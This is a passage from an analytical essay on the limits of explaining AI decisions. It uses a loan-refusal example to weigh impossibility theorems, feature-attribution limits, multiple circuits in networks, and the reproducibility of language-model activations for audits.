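The same paper gives a second argument for the conclusion. Yampolskiy writes that an explanation, in its ideal form, is a proof that the decision was correct. For example, a chess program might explain sacrificing its queen by showing that the sacrifice forces checkmate in 12 moves. Kurt Gödel proved that some true statements about whole numbers have no proof in a given formal system. If decisions correspond to such statements and explanations to proofs, then some decisions have no explanation.

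This confuses the reason that justifies a decision with the reason that produced it, the distinction drawn in the example of the Chancellor's sugar tax. The forced checkmate justifies the sacrifice, but the program may have given up its queen without having found the checkmate, because similar positions had gone well in training. Steve wants the reason that produced the decision. Once a program has finished running, the record of its steps is always a proof that it produced its output. Gödel's theorem does not rule out such a proof, though the record may be far too long to read. Yampolskiy himself adds that the mapping need not preserve the meaning of the decisions.

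Two years later, Yampolskiy was more cautious in a survey he wrote with Mario Brcic. They sort impossibility results into five classes by type of obstacle.

| Class | What gets in the way | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Finite rules cannot settle every question in a larger domain | Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will stop |
| Induction | Limited experience fits many different models | Averaged over all possible problems, no learning method beats any other |
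| Indistinguishability | Different inner workings produce the same data | A system whose outputs do not reveal its internal state |
| Trade-offs | No option is best by every criterion | Arrow's theorem that no voting rule has all of a short list of desirable properties |
| Intractability | Memory, computing power or human capacity runs out | A proof too long for anyone to survey |

The survey's classes do not correspond to the four grades of impossibility. An intractability result, for instance, may be computational, or it may be practical if it concerns only what people can read. The survey puts unexplainability under deduction and marks it "N", for not proven, on the grounds that the argument equates explanation with proof and leaves open what an explanation's accuracy is measured against. Anyone who cites the 2019 paper as a proof should know that its author has since co-written this survey,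 which lists the result as unproven.

Yampolskiy describes how he thinks people should read it in a podcast interview, Future of Life Institute's *Roman Yampolskiy on the Uncontrollability, Incomprehensibility, and Unexplainability of AI* (2021). When the host, Lucas Perry, points out that children learn something from adults' simplified explanations, Yampolskiy agrees that explanations can be lossy, meaning that they leave something out. He says they leave out more of the decision as the gap in intelligence grows, though between near equals, dropping the last variable may not matter. He allows that people with computers and narrow AI systems can do better than people without them, but expects a significant gap to remain. He calls his results a toolbox and concedes that any one of them may not seem important by itself.

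That is a claim about degree, and it is more plausible than a flat impossibility. But the counting argument can't support it, because the argument doesn't measure how much of a decision a good short explanation would miss. The 2019 paper is inconsistent on the same point. It first limits its claim to "certain decisions" of very capable systems and accepts that a program for noughts and crosses is fully explainable. By the end, it claims that "a non-trivial explanation can't be both accurate and understandable", which would cover every decision worth explaining.

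### The complexity gap theorem

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, makes the idea more precise by measuring simplicity with Kolmogorov complexity. An AI system is a function f from inputs to outputs, and an explanation is a function g that imitates f and is simple enough for people to understand. The Kolmogorov complexity K of a function is here the length of the shortest program that computes it. According to the complexity gap theorem, if K(g) is smaller than K(f) by more than a fixed constant, then f and g give different outputs for at least one input.

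The proof is by contradiction. Suppose f and g agreed on every input. They would then be the same function, so the shortest program for g would also compute f. But that program is shorter than the shortest program for f, which is impossible.

This is correct, but it adds little to the definition of K. The shortest program that matches f everywhere has length K(f), so any shorter program must differ from f somewhere. We can't learn from the theorem how much a shorter program gets wrong or which models are complex. The small loan network has an exact explanation two sentences long, and Rao notes that simple functions always have simple explanations.

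One differing input also implies little about average error. Suppose an application form has 20 yes-or-no entries, so there are 1,048,576 ways to fill it in, and an explanation gets exactly one of them wrong. If every form is equally likely, the explanation is wrong less than once in a million applications. Rao proves that the *worst-case* error is at least the smallest possible difference between two different outputs. But for a yes-or-no decision, the worst-case error is the same whether the explanation gets one form wrong or all of them.

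Rao also wrongly argues that the average error of a simpler explanation must be above zero even if some inputs never occur. Suppose the lender with the small network accepts applications only from people who earn up to $50,000. The rule for lower incomes is simpler than the full two-part rule, and it is wrong only for people who never apply, so its average error is zero.

There is a much stronger result for functions chosen at random. Such a function is a table that gives a yes or a no for every possible form, with each answer decided by a coin toss. Rao claims that any explanation even slightly shorter than the table will almost certainly get at least a quarter of the answers wrong. That claim covers too wide a range of lengths, because an explanation could store 60 per cent of the table and give whichever answer is more common in the rest, which would make at most 20 per cent of the answers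 wrong. But Rao's calculation does work for explanations up to roughly 18 per cent of the table's length, so short explanations of a random function will almost certainly be very inaccurate. Lenders would have no use for such a function, because it couldn't predict who repays. And a network with 100 inputs that fits on a laptop can't be one, because the table would need 10^30 bits.

### Why local explanations are cheap

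Rao gives better news for Steve in a theorem about explanations of single decisions. It covers functions whose output changes by at most L for each unit of change in the input. To describe such a function everywhere to within an error of δ, Rao divides the space of inputs into a grid and records one output for each cell. With d inputs, the length of the description grows roughly as

(L/δ)^d.

Ten slices for each of 100 inputs would give 10^100 cells, and Rao concludes that models with many inputs are especially hard to explain. But a function can be described without a grid. The larger loan network, for example, is itself an exact description of its outputs and takes 34 million bits. Rao's lower bound, meant to show that the growth is unavoidable, can't hold for every function of this kind, because a constant function meets the conditions and can be described exactly in one line. The grid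 also needs fewer cells if real inputs occupy only a small part of the space. In Rao's example, data with 1,000 dimensions lie close to a 10-dimensional surface, which reduces the exponent from 1,000 to 10.

If an explanation only has to work within a distance r of one input, its length grows no faster than log(Lr/δ), and the number of inputs no longer appears in the exponent. If r is small enough, the output barely changes within that distance, so a single number describes it. For larger neighbourhoods, Rao's proof has a gap, because the explanation needs many different numbers and the proof doesn't show how a short program could produce them.

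For Steve, the small-neighbourhood version gives something like "the lender refuses anyone whose income and debt are each within $3,000 of yours". This is short and true without exception, but it tells him only that people like him get refused. He would learn more from the weighted sum of 101 numbers that an auditor gets by deleting the units that are off in the larger network. The complexity gap theorem, which Rao uses to draw conclusions about regulation, doesn't rule out explanations like this, because they don't have to hold for every applicant.

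### An inequality with four conditions

A more recent theorem considers how well the AI performs. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that four conditions cannot all hold at once: the system works in a complex environment, it performs well, its explanation is completely faithful, and people can interpret the explanation. Their proof needs only a necessary condition for interpretability, so they don't define the term. They require the explanation to be short, because people can read and remember only so much.

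Their system gives each possible output y a probability Q(y|x) when it receives input x, as a chatbot does with possible replies. They measure its performance by the log-perplexity, −log Q(y|x), where y is an output that the environment counts as right. In bits, this is 0 if the system was certain of y, 1 if it gave y a probability of one half, and about 10 if it gave y one chance in a thousand. An explanation is completely faithful if a fixed program, the interpreter, can work out from it the probability of every output, to any precision. The complexity of the environment is the average of C(y|x), the length of the shortest program that produces y when given x. If ℓ is the length of the explanation in bits, the theorem is

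average of [−log Q(y|x)] + average of [ℓ + 2 log(ℓ + 1)] ≥ average of C(y|x) + c,

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on the AI, the input or the output.

Suppose you want to send y to a friend who already has x and the interpreter. First you send the explanation, which your friend uses to compute the probabilities. Then you send a codeword for y, using a standard method that gives shorter codewords to likelier outputs. An output with one chance in a thousand needs about 10 bits, plus a few extra. The explanation and the codeword together are enough to produce y, so their combined length can't be less than that of the shortest program that produces it. The logarithm in the formula accounts for the extra bits needed to mark where the explanation ends.

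If the right outputs are complex and the AI predicts them well, the codewords are short, so the explanation has to be long. Suzuki and Wang construct an extreme case in which the only right answer is a long string with no pattern. An AI that always gives this answer performs perfectly, but any faithful explanation of it has to specify the string, which takes about as many bits as the string has.

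Suzuki and Wang apply the result to language models and image generators. These have to work in complex environments, and people want both good performance and short explanations, so the explanations cannot be completely faithful. They recommend explaining only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use, and they want AI governance to assume that explanations will always be incomplete. Users could have a complete explanation if they accepted a simpler model that performs worse than the original.

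### How long an explanation does the inequality require?

Suzuki and Wang don't calculate the bound for any real system. But a program can always produce an output y by printing it character by character, so C(y|x) can't be much greater than the length of y. The theorem therefore never requires an explanation much longer than the output.

Steve's refusal is one of two possible outputs, which takes a single bit, so the inequality puts no useful constraint on explaining it. A chatbot's reply of 500 words runs to about 20,000 bits at seven bits a character, so the theorem could require an explanation of at most about 500 words, which anyone who can read the reply can also read. The true requirement would be lower, because English compresses well. Images are a harder case, because a picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels takes 24 million bits, and a text of that length would take over 40 hours to read.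 But real images contain a lot of pattern, and much of the detail in a generated image varies at random, which the log-perplexity already covers.

Suzuki and Wang point out that an explanation of the system's behaviour on every input must be at least about as long as the longest explanation for a single input. But this only raises the bound to the complexity of the most complex output, which is far below the size of the model. Their appendix notes that a model with seven billion eight-bit weights fills 56 billion bits, while a person reading day and night would get through about four billion a year, so the weights would take 14 years to read. That is a good reason not to give anyone the weights as an explanation, but neither it nor the inequality shows that every other exact explanation is long.

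The definition of faithfulness is also weaker than it sounds. For Steve's application, "refuse with probability 0.98, approve with probability 0.02" would count as completely faithful if those were the model's probabilities, even though it gives no cause. Suzuki and Wang suggest including internal causes by treating the system's internal states as part of its output. For the larger loan network, this would add the values of its 3,000 units, about 48,000 bits, to the output. The bound would then be at most about 1,200 words, which take five minutes to read.

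The constant c is negative, and in the proof it subtracts more than three times the length of the interpreter. This makes little difference if the interpreter is a short program. But if an auditor uses an AI assistant with a billion 16-bit weights to turn plain English into exact predictions, the constant subtracts more than 48 billion bits, and the inequality holds however short the explanation is. The theorem limits only what the text has to add to what the reader already knows, so a short text can still convey a lot to a reader who knows a lot.

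Finally, the conclusion about language models depends on their environment being complex in the required sense. Suzuki and Wang say there is little hope of calculating this complexity, so they offer the claim as a hypothesis. Their reason is that nobody could generate good text by computer before large language models. That history is stronger evidence that a short program for the task is hard to find than that none exists.

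### Which premises carry the conclusion

These proofs support the claim that, assuming only logic and mathematics, no one, whatever their access or budget, can write a text shorter than the model's Kolmogorov complexity that gives the model's output on every input without error. This is a logical impossibility. It applies equally to a tax code or a railway timetable, and it depends on requiring the text to be short, cover every input and contain no errors.

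The theorems don't rule out short explanations that are exact for some inputs but not all. The single rule from the coin-toss list and the 101 numbers from the larger network are both exact for Steve, and both are much shorter than any exact description of the whole model has to be.

Allowing even a tiny error can make an explanation far shorter, as Suzuki and Wang show in an appendix. They start with a simple set of probabilities for all possible outputs, then make one output, a very complex string, very slightly more likely at the expense of another. Comparing the new probabilities with the old ones reveals the complex string, so any program that computes the new ones exactly has to be roughly as long as the string or longer. But the old probabilities still predict the outputs almost as well as the new ones. By choosing a longer string and a smaller change, we can make the exact program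 as long as we like and the loss from using the old probabilities as small as we like. So a proof that an exact explanation must be enormous doesn't show that a good approximation must be too.

The demand for a short explanation is reasonable if someone has to take in all of it at once. But people often use long texts, such as dictionaries, by looking up only the part they need. An exact account of a large network might run to thousands of pages and still be useful to Steve if it had an index and the page about his application made sense on its own. None of the three papers proves or disproves that such an account exists for the lender's network.

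## Checking whether the evidence fits several reasons

Even a complete and readable account of the lender's model might not pick out one reason for refusing Steve. Someone who says "the reason cannot be found" may mean that the evidence fits several reasons and doesn't show which one produced the decision, a problem philosophers call underdetermination. Or they may mean that the decision is overdetermined, so that no single reason exists because several sets of facts were each enough to produce it. New evidence can resolve underdetermination, but it can't give an overdetermined decision a single reason.

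### A refusal with seven sufficient reasons

Suppose Steve tries another lender, which adds up points for warning flags. A past default counts for 3 points, high debts and low income for 2 each, and a recent move and a recent change of job for 1 each. The lender refuses anyone with 4 or more points. Steve has all five flags, so his total is 9.

No flag passes the "but for" test. Without the default he would still have 6 points, and without any one of the others he would have 7 or 8. But some sets of flags are sufficient reasons, meaning that they guarantee a refusal regardless of what else is on the form. Seven of these sets are minimal, so removing any flag from one of them would make it insufficient.

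| Minimal set of flags | Total |
|---|---|
| Default, high debts | 5 |
| Default, low income | 5 |
| Default, recent move | 4 |
| Default, change of job | 4 |
| High debts, low income | 4 |
| High debts, recent move, change of job | 4 |
| Low income, recent move, change of job | 4 |

There are no others. The default reaches 4 with any one other flag, which gives the four pairs that include it. Without the default, high debts and low income reach 4 together, and either one also reaches 4 with both the move and the change of job. Those last two are worth one point each, so alone they total only 2.

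To get the loan, Steve has to lose at least 6 points. The two heaviest flags are worth 5, so clearing two is never enough. Clearing three works if one of them is the default and the other two are worth at least 3 between them. (If he can't clear the default, he has to clear all four of the others.)

Steve can know everything about this decision: the rule, his flags, and what the lender would decide on each of the 32 possible forms. "Your flags total 9, and we refuse at 4" is a short, exact explanation. But if he asks which flag was the reason, there is no answer, because no flag was necessary and none was enough by itself.

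Steve would be in a different position if he had only a letter listing his five flags. The lender might count points, or it might refuse everyone with a past default and ignore the other flags, in which case the default is the single reason. The letter fits both rules, so Steve would need more evidence to know which one the lender uses. A test application with every flag except the default would provide it, because the lender would refuse that application if it counts points and approve it if it looks only at defaults.

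Even the decisions on all 32 forms may not show which flags produced a refusal. One program might add up all five flags before comparing the total with 4. Another might read the flags in the order above and stop as soon as the total reaches 4. The programs agree on every form. But on Steve's form, the second program stops after the default and the high debts. Those two flags produced the refusal, and the other three were only a backup, like the second rock that would have hit the bottle. An auditor can discover this from the code or a log of the run, but not from any number of decisions alone.

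### Inferring what someone wants from what they do

The same problem arises on a larger scale when people try to infer an agent's aims from its behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who wants to learn what a person values. They give this observer all the evidence that behaviour could provide, namely what the person would do in every situation and how the world would respond. They describe the person's values as a reward function R, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and the person's way of choosing as a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy π, meaning a complete rule for behaviour. The observer knows π and has to find a pair for which

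p(R) = π.

Their theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that ignores its reward function and always produces the given policy. So behaviour alone doesn't rule out any reward function.

Suppose a loan officer always approves safe applicants and refuses risky ones. Three explanations fit everything she will ever do. She may want loans repaid and choose well. She may want borrowers to default but always pick the action that serves this aim worst. Or she may want nothing in particular and be following a habit.

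Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity, at least as measured by Kolmogorov complexity, can't show which account is right, even though most people would choose the first because it seems simpler. Any planner and reward function that together fit the behaviour already specify how to produce it, and it takes little more to add "do this, whatever the reward". The habit account is therefore almost as short as the shortest account possible. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward function also takes only a short instruction, so the account in which the officer wants defaults and chooses badly is about as simple as the one in which the officer wants repayment and chooses well.

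Accounts that are "about as simple" as each other can still differ widely in probability, though. In the usual way of turning simplicity into probability, each extra bit halves the probability of an account, so one that is ten bits longer is 1,024 times less likely. The proof limits the difference in length but doesn't show which account is shorter. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the account people would find reasonable is considerably longer than the simplest one, because human biases take so much information to describe. But human behaviour takes a lot of information to describe too, and the reasonable account might be the shortest way to generate it. They have proved that we can't infer what someone wants from behaviour without making assumptions, and that preferring simpler accounts doesn't guarantee the right answer, but they haven't proved that it would lead to a wrong one.

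They propose to fix this by adding "normative assumptions" about what people tend to value or what counts as a mistake. They argue that people must already share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about what others want.

### What a score for each input leaves open

Many explanation tools give each input a score for its contribution to the decision. One of the most popular, SHAP, uses a method from game theory. Applied to Steve's case, the method considers adding his five flags to an empty form one at a time, in random order. A flag's score is the chance that it is the one that brings the total to 4. The default gets about 0.37, high debts and low income get 0.20 each, and the move and the change of job get about 0.12 each. These scores are accurate for flags added in random order, but all of them are positive even though clearing any single flag would not change the decision.

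*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general result about scoring methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this applicant and its average output for some comparison group. It is linear if, whenever the model only adds up separate effects of each input, each input gets the score it would get alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another common method, have both properties.

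The evidence here is the list of scores for one applicant. The user wants to know how the output would change if one input moved a little. According to the theorem, for any behaviour near the applicant and any score, some model has both that behaviour and that score. The theorem requires an input that can vary continuously, a comparison group that extends beyond the applicant's immediate neighbourhood, and a class of models rich enough to include functions made of straight pieces. Ordinary neural networks usually meet these conditions.

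For example, suppose the approval score depends only on income, and the comparison case is someone with no income, who scores 0. In one model, the approval score rises steadily to 0.4 at $40,000 and keeps rising. In another, it climbs to 0.5 at $30,000 and then falls, passing 0.4 at $40,000. Steve earns $40,000. Because both methods satisfy completeness, they attribute 0.4 to his income in both models. A raise would help him under the first model and hurt him under the second, and he can't tell which from the 0.4.

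So no test based only on the scores can be guaranteed to beat guessing. If a test has at least a chance s of being right about every model in which a raise helps, its guaranteed chance of being right about models in which a raise hurts is at most 1 − s. Tossing a suitably weighted coin does equally well without using the scores.

That is the worst case, and the networks people train in practice might be easier to explain. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of several standard datasets. They tested whether explanation methods could tell if an input should go up or down to raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. Simpler methods that look only at inputs close to the applicant's could do better on tables of data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

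To find the right answers for comparison, they made 20 copies of each example, changed one input in each copy, and ran the network. They recommend this direct approach, which is open to anyone who can run the model. The theorem is a logical limit on what a user can learn from the scores, but a user with a little more access can get around it. Another option is to score groups of inputs. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single inputs can't represent even some very simple functions whose inputs are correlated, but that scores for groups can. Steve also needs scores for groups, since his sufficient reasons are all sets of flags.

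### Many circuits in one network

Looking inside the model should help, as it did with the program that stopped early. Méloux, Portet and colleagues tested whether it leads to a single explanation in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025). They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three units each, to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit in it. They knew all its weights and internal values, and they held these and the behaviour to be explained fixed.

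They first looked for circuits that still computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network deleted, and found 85. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's units as logical steps, such as "both inputs are 1", and found an average of 536 consistent readings per circuit.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. The other checks whether the first input is 1 and the second isn't, or the reverse. To see whether the network used an algorithm, they copied internal values from a run on one input into a run on another, and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, and there were 159 ways in total to fit them to the network.

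The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the networks' hidden layers grew from two units to five. Networks that had to compute several logical functions at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. This decline levelled off after four functions.

A large number of perfect circuits may reflect a weak test, a highly redundant network, or both. By the deletion test, Steve's five flags contain 21 "circuits", because 21 of the 32 possible sets of flags are enough for a refusal. Only seven are minimal, and one sentence states the rule behind them all. Also, a part that would work alone isn't necessarily the part that the intact network relies on.

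*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) separates these possibilities with an even smaller example. An input X is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. Deleting just one of the units leaves the output correct, so three explanations pass the deletion test: A alone, B alone, and both together. Choosing the smallest circuit still leaves a tie between A alone and B alone. But if we set X to 0 and force A to 1, the output becomes 1, which rules out the explanation that uses only B, since it predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 likewise rules out the explanation that uses only A. The correct explanation is that the network has two pathways, each of which is enough on its own.

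In that example, interventions remove the uncertainty about how the network works and reveal overdetermination. According to the paper, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the pathways in a large network, where a backup pathway may operate only in some contexts.

Language models seem to have similar redundancy. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested models on two-step questions, such as one that goes from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and then to Simba's enemy, Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their values with those from a simpler question whose answer was the intermediate step. This usually made the model prefer the intermediate answer ("Simba") to the final one ("Scar"). Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. Among the questions where replacing all 12 values changed the preferred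 answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it in 3 of 10 cases for one model, 7 of 10 for another and 7 of 8 for a third. Such separate subsets were more common when the model had been less sure of its answer, although Yavuz chose the cutoff for "less sure" after seeing some of the results.

It matters whether the alternative circuits do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that, in language models with up to 1.4 billion weights, circuits made of different parts of the model performed the same computation and were interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in the analysis and found circuits that were not interchangeable. If two circuits behave differently, further tests can tell them apart, and at least one must be an incomplete account of the model.

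### What full access cannot settle

The type of intervention matters as well as the amount of access. In another experiment, Yavuz set 12 neurons to zero while a small model answered questions about capital cities, and its preference for the right answer fell by 27 per cent. This drop could mean that the neurons held the answer, or only that the model depended on some signal from them. Giving the neurons the values they had taken on questions about other countries made almost no difference. The model depended on a signal that was nearly the same for every question, so there was no sign that it carried anything about Paris in particular.

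Training records can contain information that the finished model doesn't. Suppose two lenders both give a recent move one point, one because movers in its past cases defaulted more often and the other because a manager chose the number. The finished rules are identical, so only the history shows why moving counts against Steve. For an AI system trained by reward, the records may also show what its developers rewarded, and no one has a record like that for a human loan officer. But the records don't prove what the system learned to pursue. If every high earner in the training cases repaid, a system rewarded for repaid loans might have learned to favour high earners rather than likely repayers. Testing it on an application from a high earner with ruinous debts would give better evidence of this than the records.

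Some ambiguity remains even with complete access to a network, because it comes from how we translate the network's internal numbers into the steps of an algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the translation may be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly weak conditions any network can be matched to any algorithm. They even got perfect matches to an algorithm for a language task from models with random weights, which had learned nothing. A complicated translation can itself perform the computation that we then credit to the network.

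The obvious remedy is to allow only simple translations, and most researchers use linear ones (weighted sums). This assumes that networks store information linearly, which the matching test cannot establish. The assumption is reasonable so far. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody had found a pretrained large language model that stores such a variable non-linearly, although there are examples in small networks. Sutter and colleagues also found that simpler translations were enough as training went on. So if a simple translation works on a trained model but fails on a random one, that is some evidence about what the model learned.

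Another source of ambiguity is the level of detail. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines an interpretation relative to a chosen level of abstraction, and so concludes that interpretations can't be unique. But explanations at different levels can be compatible. For example, "Your flags total 9" and a list of every addition the computer performed can both be true of the same refusal.

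Overdetermination also remains. The program that adds up all five flags treats high debts and low income identically. Swapping them leaves the program unchanged but turns "default and high debts" into "default and low income". Any fact about the program that supported one of these as the real reason would therefore support the other equally. This is a logical limit, so no future tool will overcome it. It rules out only an answer that names one set and rejects the rest, so we can still give Steve the whole rule.

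### When several correct explanations are enough

Méloux and colleagues ask whether it matters that explanations aren't unique. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions, and they use whichever is more convenient. An engineer who only wants to predict or control a network might likewise use whichever of its 85 circuits is most convenient.

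Whether that attitude is sensible depends on what the explanation is for. Anyone who wants to predict the loan officer's decisions can use any of the three accounts of her aims, since all of them give the same predictions. Someone who wants to help her get what she wants has to choose between them, because on one account that means more safe loans and on another it means more defaults. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* makes this contrast with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which we treat something as having beliefs and desires in order to predict it. On this view, we work out people's preferences in order to satisfy them, and an account that predicts well may be useless for that.

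Steve's purposes differ in the same way. If he wants to know whether the refusal followed the lender's rule, any one of the seven sets is enough. If he wants a loan next year, he needs to know which flags to clear, and he can't learn that from any single set. If he were told "default and high debts", he might spend a year paying off his debts and then be refused again with 7 points.

An auditor may instead want to know whether the lender penalises people for moving house. The recent move appears in three of the seven sets, so a lender that wants to avoid disclosing it can truthfully report one of the other four, and the auditor would miss the part of the rule she was looking for. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers report the whole set of explanations that fit equally well instead of picking one. Steve's lender could do this in one sentence stating the weights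 and the limit. For a large network, even finding all the sufficient reasons may take too much computation.

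## Checking whether physics or lost records rule it out

Suppose the lender tells Steve that it can't explain why it refused him because the information no longer exists. This is a claim about the physical world, and it is sometimes true. But people say "there is no record" in three situations: the information once existed but nobody can now recover it, nobody ever recorded it, or nobody recorded it but someone could still recompute it from other things the lender kept. Physics rules out reconstruction only if no trace survives and the information can't be recomputed.

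### What a physical barrier would look like

The laws of nature would rule out an explanation if no observation anyone could still make would distinguish one candidate reason from another. The auditor who had the small network's weights but not Steve's application was close to this situation, though a court order might have got her a copy. A court order won't help if no copy survives and nobody has the figures from another source.

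That is hard to establish, though. Deleting a file usually removes only the entry the computer uses to find it, and the contents stay on the disk until they are overwritten. The lender may have backups, and Steve may have payslips and bank statements with the same figures. Overwriting is more final, but on the usual understanding of physics it still scatters the information rather than destroying it. The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing a bit must release a little heat, so the old value still makes a tiny difference to the motion of nearby particles. No instrument could measure that difference once it has spread through a room. Some of the heat eventually leaves the Earth as radiation, and we can't catch up with it because nothing travels faster than light. An overwritten record with no copies is about as clear a case of physical loss as an auditor is likely to meet.

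True randomness would be another barrier. Suppose the lender breaks ties with a device that measures radioactive decay. On the usual reading of quantum mechanics, nothing determines the device's reading in advance, so nobody can find out why it showed 1 and not 0. But "you were level with another applicant and a random draw went against you" would still fully explain the refusal. Most AI systems instead use a formula that generates a series of random-looking numbers from a starting number, called a seed, and anyone with the seed can reproduce the series.

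### Recomputing what nobody wrote down

When the small network refused Steve, nobody recorded the totals inside its two units. We can't work out the second unit's total from its output of 0, but we can from Steve's income of $40,000: 4 − 5 = −1.

The same is true of large language models, where the saving is enormous. These models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model produces a list of numbers, its main activations, and passes it to the next layer. In a model with 80 layers, 8,192 values per layer and 2 bytes per value, one token produces

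80 × 8,192 × 2 = 1,310,720 bytes,

or about 1.3 MB. A conversation of 10,000 tokens produces about 13 GB. A company that handled a million such conversations a day would need 13 million GB of new storage daily, so it is no surprise if it keeps none of this. The conversation itself, at 4 bytes a token, takes 40 KB, which is less than the activations by a factor of about 330,000. An auditor who has those 40 KB can recompute the activations, provided that someone also kept the weights, the code and the settings.

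*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works. The auditor feeds the whole conversation, including the model's own replies, into the model and gets the activations at every position in a single pass. Reading is often three to five times faster than writing, because a model can read many tokens at a time but writes them one after another. A model of this shape has roughly 70 billion weights, so the pass takes about 700 trillion multiplications. The graphics chips that run such models can do that in seconds.

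### Why the same prompt can give different answers

A chatbot often gives different answers to the same question, which may make it seem doubtful that anyone could rerun a language model faithfully. Part of the variation is deliberate, because the software picks each token at random from the more likely ones. Engineers can turn this off by setting the "temperature" to zero, which makes the software always take the most likely token. But the answers still vary. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) recounts a test in which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. The replies were identical for the first 102 tokens and diverged at the 103rd.

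The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in a common 16-bit format. Adding 65,504, −65,504 and 1 from left to right gives 1. Adding the last two first gives −65,503, which the format can't represent. The computer rounds this to −65,504, so the total is 0.

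A server processes requests from many users in one batch, and the chip splits up its sums differently depending on the batch's size. Willison (2025) quotes the laboratory's conclusion that replies vary mainly because "the load (and thus batch-size) nondeterministically varies". So one customer's reply can depend on how many others are using the service.

Rounding changes a reply only when two tokens are almost equally likely. That is rare for any one token, but a long reply has many tokens where it can happen. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* that the two most likely tokens were within about 10 per cent of each other in probability at about 1 position in 100. Once one token changes, the model continues from a different text. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) saw in *LLM-42* that replies typically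 matched for hundreds of tokens and then quickly diverged.

Changing the chip can also change a model's reply. Cooper and colleagues ran three models on three types of graphics chip at temperature zero. Between 31 and 100 per cent of the questions got a different reply on at least one type, depending on the model and the set of questions. But a different reply need not mean a different decision. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) looked at 188 requests in which a model had to choose a software function to call, and changing the batch altered the call in only two.

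Most of this affects an auditor who has the model write its reply again. Feeding in the recorded reply avoids the problem, because the text is fixed and one changed token can't alter what follows. Karvonen and colleagues found that, with the recorded text and the same seed, the model would choose the same next token over 98 per cent of the time. The recomputed activations are still only approximate. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, compared the scores a model gave to possible next tokens when it wrote a text and when it read the text back. With ordinary settings in one popular serving program, only 53 of 384 comparisons matched to the last bit.

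Differences that small seldom matter to someone who wants to know which facts about Steve led to the refusal. But they do matter if "approve" and "refuse" were almost equally likely. Rounding may then have decided between them, and Steve might have got the loan if he had applied at a quieter time of day. In that case, an explanation that cited only his debts would leave out part of the cause.

### What exact replay costs

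Some purposes, such as proving that a provider ran the model it charged for, require an exact match. The usual fix is to make the chip add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With this fix, the model gave the same reply all 1,000 times Thinking Machines Lab ran its prompt.

The fix slows the server by an amount that depends on the method. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) puts the slowdown at 61.5 per cent in the laboratory's original version and an average of 34.35 per cent in SGLang, another popular serving program. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests together, and although only one needed an exact match, the fix applied to all of them and the server's output fell by 56 per cent. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, measured losses of up to 74 per cent. They recovered much of this by always padding the batch to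 the same size, so that the chip could keep using its faster methods. Qi and colleagues keep only the protected request's layout constant, and report a delay of 0.5 to 0.8 per cent over standard batching. These studies use different baselines, so their figures don't form a single trend, but a company could choose to accept any of these slowdowns.

A setting called "deterministic" doesn't guarantee an exact match. Qin and colleagues tested such settings in two serving programs, and with one of the two models every configuration failed in some cases. They then built their own program, Vosti, and used proof-checking software to verify that its output for a request doesn't depend on batching or on what is in the server's memory. Vosti's output matched in all 5,488 comparisons, though it runs more slowly than the ordinary settings. This refutes the claim that exact replay is impossible in principle.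 *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) likewise calls exact replay a "tractable engineering problem".

Most of these guarantees hold only for one type of chip and one version of the software. But an auditor without access to the original chip may still be able to reproduce its results, provided they know which type of chip the provider used. Badash and colleagues worked out how three generations of NVIDIA chips round and add, and reproduced their matrix multiplications bit for bit on an ordinary processor. These multiplications make up most of a model's computation.

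None of this helps much with an old conversation if the provider used ordinary settings and never logged the batches. The auditor could try many batch sizes to see which ones reproduce the reply, but several might, and the activations they produce could differ in their last digits. The auditor may then be unable to recover the exact activations, though a close approximation is easy to get.

### Changed pages, tools and models

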